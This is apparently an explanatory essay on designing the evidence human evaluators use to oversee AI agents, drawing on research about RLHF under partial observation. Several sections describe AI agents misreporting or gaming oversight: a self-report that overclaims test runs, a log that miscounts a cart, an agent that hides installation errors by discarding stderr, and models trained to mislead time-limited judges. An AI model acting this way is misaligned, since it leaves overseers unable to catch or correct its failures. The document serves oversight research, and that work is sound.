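# Designing the evidence human evaluators see during AI oversight

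## What human evaluators see when they oversee an AI system

In human oversight of AI, people judge what an AI system has done so that they can correct it, stop it or reject its work. Developers rely on oversight when they train language models, companies rely on it when they let AI software edit code or buy things, and safety teams rely on it when something has gone wrong. Evaluators rarely watch all of the work. They judge it from evidence such as a video clip, a text record, a few screenshots or the system's own written description of what it did. The choice of evidence limits which mistakes they can catch.

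Human evaluators can believe an AI system's log even when it is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that operates a web browser for its user. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant called TangleTown in the cart. One participant, P5, added garlic puffs and fries to the order. P5 believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, although the cart in the browser held only two.

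This was the only wrong result among the nine completed attempts at the task, so it is an anecdote and cannot be used to estimate an error rate. It is notable because P5 did check. Magentic-UI's screen showed a text account of the run on one side (the plan, each action, and summaries of groups of actions) and a live view of the browser on the other, with automatic screenshots at regular intervals. The researchers list P5 among the participants who used text and screenshots to verify results during the session, and not among the seven who used the live view. Those lists cover all the tasks, so they do not establish what P5 looked at before accepting the order.

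P5 was the evaluator, a person who judges an AI system's work in order to train the system, approve the work or investigate it. Magentic-UI was the agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps. It can click buttons, scroll pages and run code. The trajectory is everything that happened in one run, whether or not anyone recorded it. During this run, an item failed to reach the cart, but the log line that P5 relied on did not show this. The environment state is the actual condition of the files, accounts, web pages or objects that the agent acted on, in this case a cart with two items in it. An observation channel is a route by which information about the system's behaviour reaches the evaluator. P5 had several of these channels and trusted the log.

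Engineers who test agents make a similar distinction between record and result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the database holds a reservation. The guide uses "trajectory" as a synonym for transcript, a common usage that leaves no name for the events that no text recorded. It also mentions WebArena, a set of test tasks for web agents, which for some tasks checks the data behind the website because a confirmation page can appear when no order exists. By that standard, the web page on which someone counted the items in P5's cart is also only a channel, a view of the environment state, though much closer to that state than the log was.

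The agent also has only a partial view. *AgentMercury* (2026), which presents a method for generating simulated business environments, formalizes this. At each step, the environment is in some state *s*, and the agent picks an action *a* based on its history *h* of past actions and observations. The environment then moves to a new state *s′* = *T*(*s*, *a*), where *T* is a fixed rule. The agent receives an observation drawn from a distribution *O*(· | *s′*, *a*), not *s′* itself, and adds the action and the observation to its history before choosing again.

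Two different states can produce the same observation in this scheme. Suppose a restaurant's page flashes "added" before the server rejects an item. The agent's history then contains three additions, and an accurate account of that history is wrong about the cart. The log that P5 read may have accurately reported such a history, or the model may have made up the third item. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not report which happened. The evaluator is one step further removed than the agent and sees a selection from the history *h*, sometimes paraphrased by a model and sometimes accompanied by separate records of the environment.

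### The observation channels

Most of the evidence that evaluators use comes through five channels.

| Channel | What it records | Who or what produces it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera views and screenshots | How a scene or a page looked from one position at one time | A camera, a simulator or the browser software | Anything outside the frame, behind an object, further down the page or between two captures |
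| Transcripts | The ordered text of a run: messages, written reasoning where the operator keeps it, tool calls and tool results | Software assembles it, but the model wrote much of the text | Effects that no tool result mentioned |
| Tool logs | The agent's tool calls and their results | Software, not the agent | The reasons for a call, and any effect that the tool did not return |
| Model-written summaries | A selection of the run in a model's words | The agent itself or another model | Steps that the model dropped and errors that it did not notice |
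| Diffs | The lines added to and removed from files | Software that compares two versions | Files that should have changed and did not, how the program behaves when it runs, and actions outside the files |

The channels overlap. A full transcript includes the tool calls and usually ends with the agent's self-report, which is its account of what it did. It may also include written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working through a problem. An evaluator may therefore see software's record of an action, the reasoning that preceded it and the agent's later description of it in one column of text, often in the same typeface.

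The pizza order shows why the column on who produces the evidence matters. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as a team of components under a lead model, which assigns each step of the plan to a suitable component. The browser component carries out its step and sends back a list of its actions and a screenshot of the final page. The lead model reads this, judges whether the step is complete, and writes the final answer for the user. Neither paper identifies which component wrote the line about three items, but the design suggests that it was the agent's own description of its work. If so, the study's "log" belongs in the table's row for model-written summaries, because a strict tool log would have recorded each click and whatever the page returned.

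Some evaluators can also see what an agent's tool calls did on the computer where it runs. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, attaches system observations to every tool call: which processes started, which files changed, and what was sent over the network. The argument is that an agent's reply obscures what the agent did, while a bare record of a tool call obscures both the reasoning before it and the effect after it. For P5's order, a record of the traffic between the browser and the restaurant's server might have shown whether the browser ever requested the third item and how the server responded.

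Evidence captured by software can also be incomplete. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared material for a later experiment, they found that Magentic-UI had taken some screenshots before the page loaded and that the agent had cited text it had never scrolled to. They captured the missing views by hand, but an ordinary user would have seen a blank or irrelevant screenshot with a caption describing what it should have shown.

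### Why an evaluator misses a failure

An evaluator can miss a failure because the evidence does not contain it, because they do not find it in the evidence, or because they see it and misread it. People who design oversight need to know which cause applies, since a remedy for one can fail to help with another or make it worse.

Someone who sees only the line about three items cannot discover that the cart holds two, no matter how much time, care or training they have. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a paper on training AI systems from human ratings when the raters see only part of what happened, gives an example with higher stakes, in which an AI system manages a person's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it is not. The client cannot catch the failure from that assurance alone and needs another source of information, such as a bank statement.

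Now suppose that the evaluator has every screenshot from a long run, and that one of them, well past the hundredth, shows the cart with two items. A tired or hurried person is still likely to miss it. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that judge long computer tasks, describes tasks where a judge may need details scattered over hundreds of screenshots and action logs, for example to establish that the agent shared a sensitive file with the intended people and nobody else. The evaluator needs a way to find the right screenshot, and another channel of evidence would add more material to search.

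An evaluator can find the right evidence and still misread it. For example, an evaluator might open the right page, see a small "3" beside the cart icon and conclude that all three dishes are in the cart, when the number counts portions and the agent has ordered the fries twice. Better search would not prevent this mistake. The evaluator needs to know how the site counts, or to have a display that makes the count clear. *When Your AIs Deceive You* draws a related distinction between a person who does not observe the full environment and one who does not fully understand it, and notes that either may fail to detect an AI system's lie.

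When an evaluator misses a failure, someone who knows the right answer can usually find the cause by reviewing the evidence the evaluator had. If nobody can point to a place where the failure shows, the evidence did not contain it. If someone can, they can show it to the evaluator. An evaluator who recognizes the failure immediately had trouble finding it, while one who still doesn't see it would have misread the evidence anyway.

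P5's mistake could be classified in three ways. If the log alone counts as the evidence, the failure was missing from the evidence. But the interface also had a browser panel, and if the cart was open there, the failure was on the screen and P5 did not find it. The mistake could also be called a misreading, because P5 understood the words but may have taken the agent's account of its work for a record kept by software. The published description does not give enough detail to choose between these. Anyone who classifies a miss has to say first whether the evidence includes everything the evaluator could have opened or only what the evaluator did open.

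### When people evaluate

Evaluators see this evidence when they rate outputs for training, approve work, or investigate an incident. The time they have and the consequences of missing a problem differ across these three tasks.

Ratings have the most lasting effect because they shape how a model behaves afterwards. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of instructions and good answers. They then have the model produce more than one answer to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would like an answer and express this as a score. Finally, they adjust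 the language model so that its answers score higher. The raters see only a sample of answers, and the reward model predicts their preferences for the rest. Developers use this method because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, and people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

In the usual interface, a rater sees only two answers side by side and picks one, sometimes on a scale of five or eight points that runs from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Lambert points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. In the experiments behind *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of the method, raters compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot. Their instructions told them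 to judge only events they had witnessed in the clip. This rule spares raters from guessing, but it also means that a failure outside the clip cannot lower the rating, even though the reward model trained on these ratings later scores behaviour that no rater watched.

People still do some of this work, but how much is not public. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and where software can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers can produce the preference automatically. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference selection among the jobs for which it engages workers through outside platforms.

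A user can approve a single action or a piece of finished work, and Magentic-UI has a procedure for each. Mozannar and colleagues base action approval on whether the step can be undone. Uploading a file always requires the user's consent, scrolling never does, and a language model decides whether to ask about actions in between, such as clicking a button. When the run is over, the user receives a final answer and can review the agent's actions or ask questions about them. A user approving an action in advance has only a proposal to judge, while one approving finished work can inspect the result if they think to do so and have the time. Participant P5, for example, was running two other tasks in the same session.

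An investigator starts from a noticed or suspected failure and works backwards. *AgentCanary* distinguishes two lines of inquiry that a complete record supports. The first covers how the agent perceived the risk, what alternatives it considered, and whether it gave a warning before it acted. The second covers whether the action changed the system, which files or accounts it affected, and whether sensitive data got out. Transcripts are mainly evidence about the agent's decision, and system records are mainly evidence about the consequences. Investigators generally have more time than raters, but they depend on what someone decided, before the run began, to record. During P5's session, anyone in the room could have opened the cart and counted the items. A week later the cart would probably have been empty, and an investigator would have had only the log, which listed three items, and any screenshots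 Magentic-UI had saved.

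## Listing the failures each channel can and cannot reveal

Designers should look for gaps in the evidence before a run begins, and they can do the first step on paper. They list the failures that matter and, for each one, describe what the evaluator would see in a given channel if the agent had succeeded and what the evaluator would see if it had failed in that way. If the two descriptions match, that failure is a blind spot for the channel.

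Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and then run the project's tests. The agent edits the code but never runs the tests.

| Channel | The agent ran the tests and they passed | The agent never ran the tests | Blind spot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | The edited source files | The same edited source files | Yes |
| Self-report | "All tests pass" | "All tests pass", or no mention of tests | Yes, whenever the agent overclaims |
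| Screenshot at the end of the run | The finished code in an editor | The finished code in an editor | Yes, unless the test results are in view |
| Model-written summary | A line about passing tests | The same line, if the summarizer relied on the self-report | Often |
| Tool log | A call to the test program, with its results | No such call | No, if the log is complete |
| Full transcript | The call, its results and the agent's claim | The claim without the call | No, if the transcript is complete |

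The diff cannot show whether the agent ran the tests, because running tests does not change the source files. Some test programs leave a cache folder behind, but developers usually keep such folders out of the diff. The self-report fails when the agent overclaims, meaning it reports work that the record shows it did not do. The tool log does differ between the two cases, but only because a line is missing when the tests were not run. The evaluator has to notice that the line is missing and know that the log would have contained it. If the software records only some of the agent's tools, or cuts long logs short, a missing line is weak evidence that the tests were not run.

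A small change in a failure can change which channel reveals it. If an agent runs the tests and then makes one more edit, the tool log contains a passing test result, and only the order of the calls reveals the problem. If the agent instead deletes a failing test and runs the rest, the log ends with a passing result, but the diff, which doesn't help in the first case, contains the deletion. Each of these failures needs its own row, because an entry as vague as "testing problems" wouldn't identify the channel that reveals each one. Repeating this for every failure on the list produces a table of failures by channel, including any that no channel reveals.

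### How far a channel can take an evaluator

Success and failure often look similar without looking identical. An agent that skipped the tests may be somewhat less likely to mention them, for example. Total variation distance, or TV, measures how much the two cases differ. Let *P*(*o*) be the probability that the evaluator sees observation *o* after a success, and *Q*(*o*) the probability that they see it after a failure. Then

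TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*o*) − *Q*(*o*)|,

where the sum runs over every possible observation. TV is 0 if the two cases produce each observation equally often, and 1 if they have no observation in common.

Now suppose that half of all runs fail. The best anyone can do on seeing *o* is to pick whichever case makes *o* more probable, and this gives the right answer with probability ½ Σ max(*P*(*o*), *Q*(*o*)). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, and *P* and *Q* each add up to 1, so the total comes to

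(1 + TV)/2.

No evaluator, however expert or patient, can be right more often than this. In a complete blind spot, TV is 0 and the evaluator can do no better than chance.

In an invented example, 90% of the agent's final messages contain "all tests pass" after a successful test run, and 10% do not mention tests. After a skipped test run, the figures are 60% and 40%. TV is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so the ceiling is 65%, which an evaluator reaches by rejecting every run whose message omits the tests. If the same evaluator has a tool log that loses the test call in 5% of successful runs and is otherwise complete, a test call appears in 95% of successful runs and none of the skipped ones. TV is then 0.95, and the ceiling rises to 97.5%.

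Usually fewer than half of runs fail, which makes accuracy a poor measure. If one run in twenty fails, an evaluator who approves everything is right 95% of the time. However common failures are, the detection rate (the share of failures that evaluators identify) minus the share of good runs that they wrongly reject cannot exceed TV. With only the final messages above, the evaluator catches 40% of the failures and wrongly rejects 10% of the good runs, a difference of exactly 0.3. To catch 90% of the failures from those messages, they would have to reject 85% of the good runs.

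A summary cannot raise this bound if the model writing it sees only the transcript. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard ranking from statistics, in which one channel is at least as informative as another if someone could produce the second from the first, possibly with some randomness, without knowing what really happened. A transcript is therefore at least as informative as any summary written from it alone, so the summary's TV is at most the transcript's. A busy person may still do better with the summary, because the bound describes an ideal evaluator who takes in everything and knows both *P* and *Q*.

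Training can also change *Q*. If raters reward the words "all tests pass", an agent that skips the tests may learn to write them every time. In the example, TV for the final message would then drop from 0.3 to 0.1 and the ceiling from 65% to 55%, even though the channel itself had not changed.

### What training does with a blind spot

*When Your AIs Deceive You* analyzes what RLHF teaches an agent when its evaluator sees only part of each trajectory. A trajectory *τ* has return *G*(*τ*), the sum of the rewards collected along it. The rewards represent everything the evaluator cares about, so *G* measures how good the trajectory really was. The agent sees the full state of its environment, but the evaluator sees only *O*(*τ*), the evidence that a fixed observation function *O* produces from the trajectory. In the main theorem *O* is deterministic, so a given trajectory always produces the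 same evidence.

On seeing evidence *o*, the evaluator forms a belief *B*(*τ′* | *o*), a probability for each trajectory *τ′* that might lie behind it. They then value the run at the average return of the trajectories they have in mind:

G_obs(*τ*) = Σ *B*(*τ′* | *O*(*τ*)) · *G*(*τ′*).

G_obs is the return as it appears to the evaluator. Given two runs, evaluators tend to prefer the one with the higher G_obs. They choose almost at random when the values are close and almost always choose the higher one when the gap is large. This pattern is called Boltzmann rationality.

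Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns G_obs instead of *G*, up to a constant that makes no difference. Training pushes the agent to maximize J_obs, the average of G_obs over its runs, although the developers wanted it to maximize *J*, the average of *G*.

The evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a run. The overestimation error *E*⁺(*τ*) is the amount by which G_obs exceeds *G*, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error *E*⁻(*τ*) is the amount by which *G* exceeds G_obs, or zero if it does not. Lang's blog post on *When Your AIs Deceive You* considers answers that are either right or wrong, with evaluators who are always sure of their verdict. In that case, the average overestimation error is the probability that an answer is wrong and the evaluator accepts it. Dividing this probability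 by the share of answers that are wrong gives the miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate.

The paper defines two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing the trained agent with one that does best by the true return *G*:

- Deceptive inflation: the trained agent has a higher average overestimation error than the comparison agent, and a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification: the trained agent has a lower average underestimation error than the comparison agent, and a lower *J*. It corrects an unfairly low opinion of its work, but at the expense of the work.

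Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrates both with a childhood example in AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), a podcast interview. His parents tell him to clean the house, but he would rather play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch would be deceptive inflation. It would be overjustification if he carried the broom through the living room on every trip so his parents see him working, because the detour takes time and disturbs them while they are trying to watch television.

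Neither definition mentions intent. Emmons explains that this was deliberate, because trial and error can select behaviour that misleads people even if the agent has no model of what they believe. The choice of comparison agent also matters. Almost any agent would look deceptive compared with one that taught people as much as possible, even if it left out only irrelevant facts, such as the contents of a phone book. If the comparison is instead with an agent that does the job well, an agent is at fault only for misleading people about things that affect the reward. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, questions whether overjustification is always bad, since a developer who worries about faults in an AI system might willingly give up some performance to learn what it is doing. The definition can count this as a loss because *G* covers only the task, unless the developer includes the value of the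 information in the rewards.

Theorem 4.5 connects the two behaviours to training. With deterministic observations, an agent that is optimal by J_obs but not by *J* must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with an agent that is optimal by *J* but not by J_obs. For any agent, J_obs − *J* equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Moving from the truly best agent to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers *J*, so this difference grows, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. Rising overestimation together with the higher J_obs meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and falling underestimation together with the lower *J* meets the definition of overjustification.

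The theorem assumes a deterministic channel to guarantee that RLHF learns G_obs. A log file written by fixed software roughly meets this assumption. Screenshots taken at irregular moments do not, and neither does a summary that would come out differently if the model wrote it again. The theorem does not cover such channels, but that is not evidence that they are safer.

### Hiding a failed installation

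In the paper's main example, an agent has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, which lets programs use the card for computation. The evaluator sees a log of what the commands printed, but not the commands. The agent earns 1 for installing the drivers. It can then stop, try to install CUDA in the normal way, or try with `2>/dev/null` at the end of the command, which discards error messages. It earns another 10 if the CUDA installation works and loses 5 if it fails. If the agent hides the failure, it loses a further *r*, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

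If the log goes quiet after the drivers, there are two explanations. The agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and thrown away the error, for a return of 1 − 5 − *r* = −4 − *r*. Let *h* be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability they give to the hidden failure. To them the quiet log is worth

(1 − *h*) · 1 + *h* · (−4 − *r*) = 1 − *h*(5 + *r*).

A failure that appears in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4. When CUDA installs successfully, both ways of installing it leave the same log, so only failures matter to the comparison. Hiding them earns better ratings when

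1 − *h*(5 + *r*) > −4, which means *h* < 5/(5 + *r*).

With *r* = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. An evaluator who is 70% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure still teaches the agent to conceal, because the evaluator prefers the innocent explanation so strongly to an admitted failure that even a modest chance of it makes the quiet log rate higher. The threshold falls as *r*, the evaluator's dislike of concealment, grows. At *r* = 20, suspicion of just over 20% is enough to make hiding a failure rate worse than admitting it.

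Here is how the agent's three options compare when CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, the evaluator's suspicion is 50% and *r* = 1:

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average return | Average return as it appears to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The researchers ran this setting with a simulated evaluator. The trained agent hid its errors, and the average overestimation error was 1.5, the gap between 4.5 and 3. When they varied *r* and the evaluator's suspicion, the agent switched from hiding to normal logging where the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show how suspicious real evaluators are, because the simulated evaluator's choices all came from a formula.

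Enough suspicion stops the hiding but may not make the agent behave well. In another setting, CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing and the evaluator's suspicion is higher, at 90%. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, because attempting CUDA lowers the average return from 1 to −2.5. But the evaluator now rates a quiet log so low, at −4.4, that the agent learns overjustification: it attempts the installation with logging on to show that it is not hiding anything.

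Reducing the suspicion would not help, because the agent would go back to hiding. A concealed attempt always looks better than stopping, because it leaves either the same log as stopping or a visible success. An attempt becomes worthwhile when CUDA's chance of success reaches one in three. If the chance is lower than that but above zero, no level of suspicion will train the agent to stop. The blind-spot exercise would have revealed this problem with the channel, since "stopped" and "failed and hid the error" have the same entry. A tool log that included the commands would distinguish them.

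### Logs that nobody needs

In the paper's second example, the agent installs Python and then, if it chooses, NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The default installation prints only errors, so it prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can add a `--verbose` flag, which prints a long log that the evaluator would rather not see. A successful installation is worth 5, a failed one is worth −1, and a successful one with the long log is worth 5 − *r*. If the log shows nothing after the Python installation, either NumPy installed successfully with the default settings or the agent never tried to install it. Let *t* be the evaluator's trust, the probability they assign to the first explanation.

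With a 50% chance of success and *r* = 1, and counting only what happens after the Python step, a quiet attempt is worth ½ · 5 − ½ · 1 = 2 on average, a verbose attempt 1.5 and no attempt 0. But doing nothing leaves a quiet log, which the evaluator values at 5*t*. The verbose attempt hides nothing, so they correctly value it at 1.5. When trust *t* is below 30%, the verbose attempt looks best and the agent learns to produce pages of output that nobody wants. Above 30%, the agent learns to skip NumPy and get credit for installing it.

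Installing NumPy quietly never looks best to raters, however trusting they are, because a successful install leaves the same log as doing nothing and a failed one leaves an error. Telling raters to be more or less trusting would therefore only switch the agent between two bad habits, verbose logging and skipping NumPy. The simulations again match the formula, except in four settings where the agent used verbose logging although the formula predicted it would skip NumPy. Printing the single line "NumPy installed" by default would let raters distinguish a successful quiet install from doing nothing, without the length of a verbose log.

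### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF treats a judgment about a log that shows no errors as a judgment about what the agent actually did. If the developers knew the evaluator's belief *B* exactly, they could train the reward model to find a return function whose expected values under *B* reproduce the evaluator's choices.

This can still go wrong, because more than one return function may fit the feedback. *B* can be treated as a matrix that turns the returns of all trajectories into the apparent values of all observations. Its kernel, ker *B*, contains every change to *G* that averages out to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever they observe. Such a change would not affect any of their choices. Some of these changes are impossible, however, because *G* has to be a sum of rewards for the individual states in a run. The operation Γ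 adds up those rewards, and its image, im Γ, is the set of return functions that can arise this way. The paper calls the intersection of ker *B* and im Γ the ambiguity. It contains the possible changes to the return function that no amount of feedback could detect.

The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so feedback determines only the average reward for the two kinds of success. Both have a true reward of 10. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, rewards of 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors discarded would fit the ratings just as well. An agent trained on those values would hide its errors.

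In the NumPy example, the evaluator cannot tell a silent success from no attempt, but ratings of other runs can resolve the ambiguity. The reward model can learn how failing compares with stopping from a run that stops at once and a run that attempts NumPy at once and visibly fails. It can then use a run that installs Python and visibly fails on NumPy to work out the value of installing Python and stopping. With that value, it can work out the value of a silent success from the rating of the quiet log, provided that the evaluator gives both explanations some probability.

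The researchers tried the correction in four settings, all with *r* = 1:

| Setting | Evaluator's belief about a quiet log | Standard RLHF | RLHF corrected for the belief | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% that it hides a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% that it hides a failure | Attempts CUDA with normal logging | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
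| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% that NumPy installed | Skips NumPy | Quiet attempt | Quiet attempt |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% that NumPy installed | Verbose attempt | Quiet attempt | Quiet attempt |

The correction reached the best behaviour in three of the four settings, but theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. Both CUDA settings have the ambiguity described above, and the researchers attribute the correction's success in the second to luck. They prove that, where there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. Anyone using the correction would still have to find out what evaluators believe, which was given in the simulation.

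### Relaxing the assumptions

The model idealizes the evaluator as one person with fixed values who compares averages correctly, apart from some noise, and assigns a probability to every possible trajectory. Real evaluators don't meet these assumptions, and the researchers expect practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones they prove. The model also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so the agent can influence the evidence through its actions but cannot write it. This excludes self-reports, the channel over which an agent has the most control.

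*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features, the few properties of a trajectory that the evaluator cares about. Each piece of evidence gets a list of numbers for how strongly the evaluator thinks each feature is present. The evaluator's rating is the sum of those numbers, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes that feature. The ambiguity disappears if the true feature list of every possible trajectory can be produced by scaling and adding the lists for the evidence the evaluator has rated.

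One of Lang and Forré's examples is a code review with four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator sees four pieces of code in full. One contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator believes that none of them does. Their ratings therefore don't show how they feel about vulnerabilities, and a reward model that gave higher reward to vulnerable code would fit the ratings perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even though they still miss the first vulnerability.

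This suggests giving evaluators at least one example of each important failure in a form they can recognize. That would not be enough by itself, because the calculation must also account for the evaluator having missed the first vulnerability. Otherwise, their good rating of that code would count as evidence that they do not mind vulnerabilities much. Lang and Forré propose building a richer set of features from the internal workings of a large AI model, which they hope will cover whatever features people use. Their paper is purely theoretical and does not test this.

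Emmons and colleagues drop the other restriction and let an AI assistant act directly on what a person sees. Their assistant fully shares the person's goals, though it has to learn what they are, and it often has good reason to be open. In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The person decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if CUDA works and loses 2 if it does not. Without a log, the person should not run the experiment, because it would lose 0.5 on average. If the assistant turns logging back on, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, for an average gain of 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, unlike the agent trained on ratings of a partial log, which learned to hide them.

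But even this assistant sometimes does best by removing evidence. Suppose a person asks for a list of the CUDA versions available to install, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the other software on the machine. If it has no other way to communicate, it should delete the incompatible versions from the list. Each deletion removes information on its own, but the shortened list tells someone who knows the assistant's rule more than the full list would, because every version left on it will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the person knows the rule and responds to it in the best way, the two can always do as well as possible without reducing the information available to someone who knows the rule. An evaluator who receives filtered evidence should therefore also receive the filtering rule, and the blind-spot exercise should take that rule into account.

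In a last example, someone who sometimes makes mistakes has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. If the person follows the same noisy choice rule as the evaluator in the installation example, with a standard amount of noise, they earn about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The summary does better because a person who knows that only 1 is at stake chooses carelessly and picks the worse setting about 27% of the time. The calculation leaves out the effort of reading the manual, which is the most familiar reason for preferring a summary.

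## Giving evaluators the source material when their ratings train a model

When ratings train a model, missing evidence can make later failures more likely. RLHF makes highly rated kinds of output more common, so a fault that raters could not see can spread along with whatever made the faulty outputs attractive. An evaluator who reviews a single piece of work with evidence missing may also approve a failure, but that approval does not make the next failure more likely.

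Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics. Their subject is a model's habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but the result covers any unwanted behaviour. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the simplest case, every faulty answer has reward *r*₁ and every sound answer has reward *r*₀, which gives

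odds of a fault after training = odds before training × *e*^(*β*(*r*₁ − *r*₀)).

Suppose that 10% of answers are faulty and that they score one point higher than sound ones, perhaps because a confident wrong answer looks better than a hesitant right one. The share of faulty answers rises to 23% at *β* = 1, 69% at *β* = 3 and 94% at *β* = 5. If the two kinds of answer score the same, the share stays at 10%, so hiding a fault does not by itself make it more common. But hiding it removes the penalty that would have offset the advantage of a confident tone. Real rewards also vary within each group, and Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimization pressure a few faulty answers with very high scores can make the fault more common, even if faulty answers score lower on average.

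### Judges with three to ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on how well people judge a model before and after this kind of training. For question answering, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, mostly stories, that average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words). They kept two answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage and the model's argument in front of them.

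For programming, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. They could write their own tests and run the program on them.

These judges did not supply the training signal. For question answering, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on votes from ChatbotArena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' replies, and a task-specific one, trained on other people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY questions. For programming, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest benchmark tests. This was meant to imitate the judges, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

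| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after training | Judges' error rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

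Training barely improved the models' accuracy in any of the three settings. The third column covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two rates are for the same problems. With the task-specific reward model, the judges' detection rate fell from 59% to 35%, and their overall error rate ended up above 50%. The judges tried just as hard after training. On questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

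The trained question-answering model invented statistics and quotations that sounded relevant, whereas the original model's were sometimes nonsense. It also chose real passages that seemed to support wrong answers. It argued consistently for one answer, while the original model sometimes argued for one and ended up defending the other, and its logical errors were harder to spot. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Judges who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One program passed all four of a judge's tests, and the judge was 100% confident in it, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

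### What the reward model could see

The judges had the story, though not enough time to read it all, but the reward models were never given it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll discovered this by reading the experiment's code, and reported it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025). During training, both reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. A reward model can learn from these what a convincing argument sounds like, but it can't check the argument against the story.

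The model in training saw little more, because the code cut each story to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the cut stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model that cannot find the right answer can still learn to argue well for a guess. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

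Those runs reproduced the pattern in the training curves, with reward rising while accuracy slipped. Chandna and colleagues then made three changes at once. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

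To test how much the story mattered, they removed it and kept the other two changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the decline in the original experiment must have depended partly on the older model or the prompts, which they did not test separately. They also did not try giving the story to only the reward model or only the model in training, so it is unclear which model's access mattered more.

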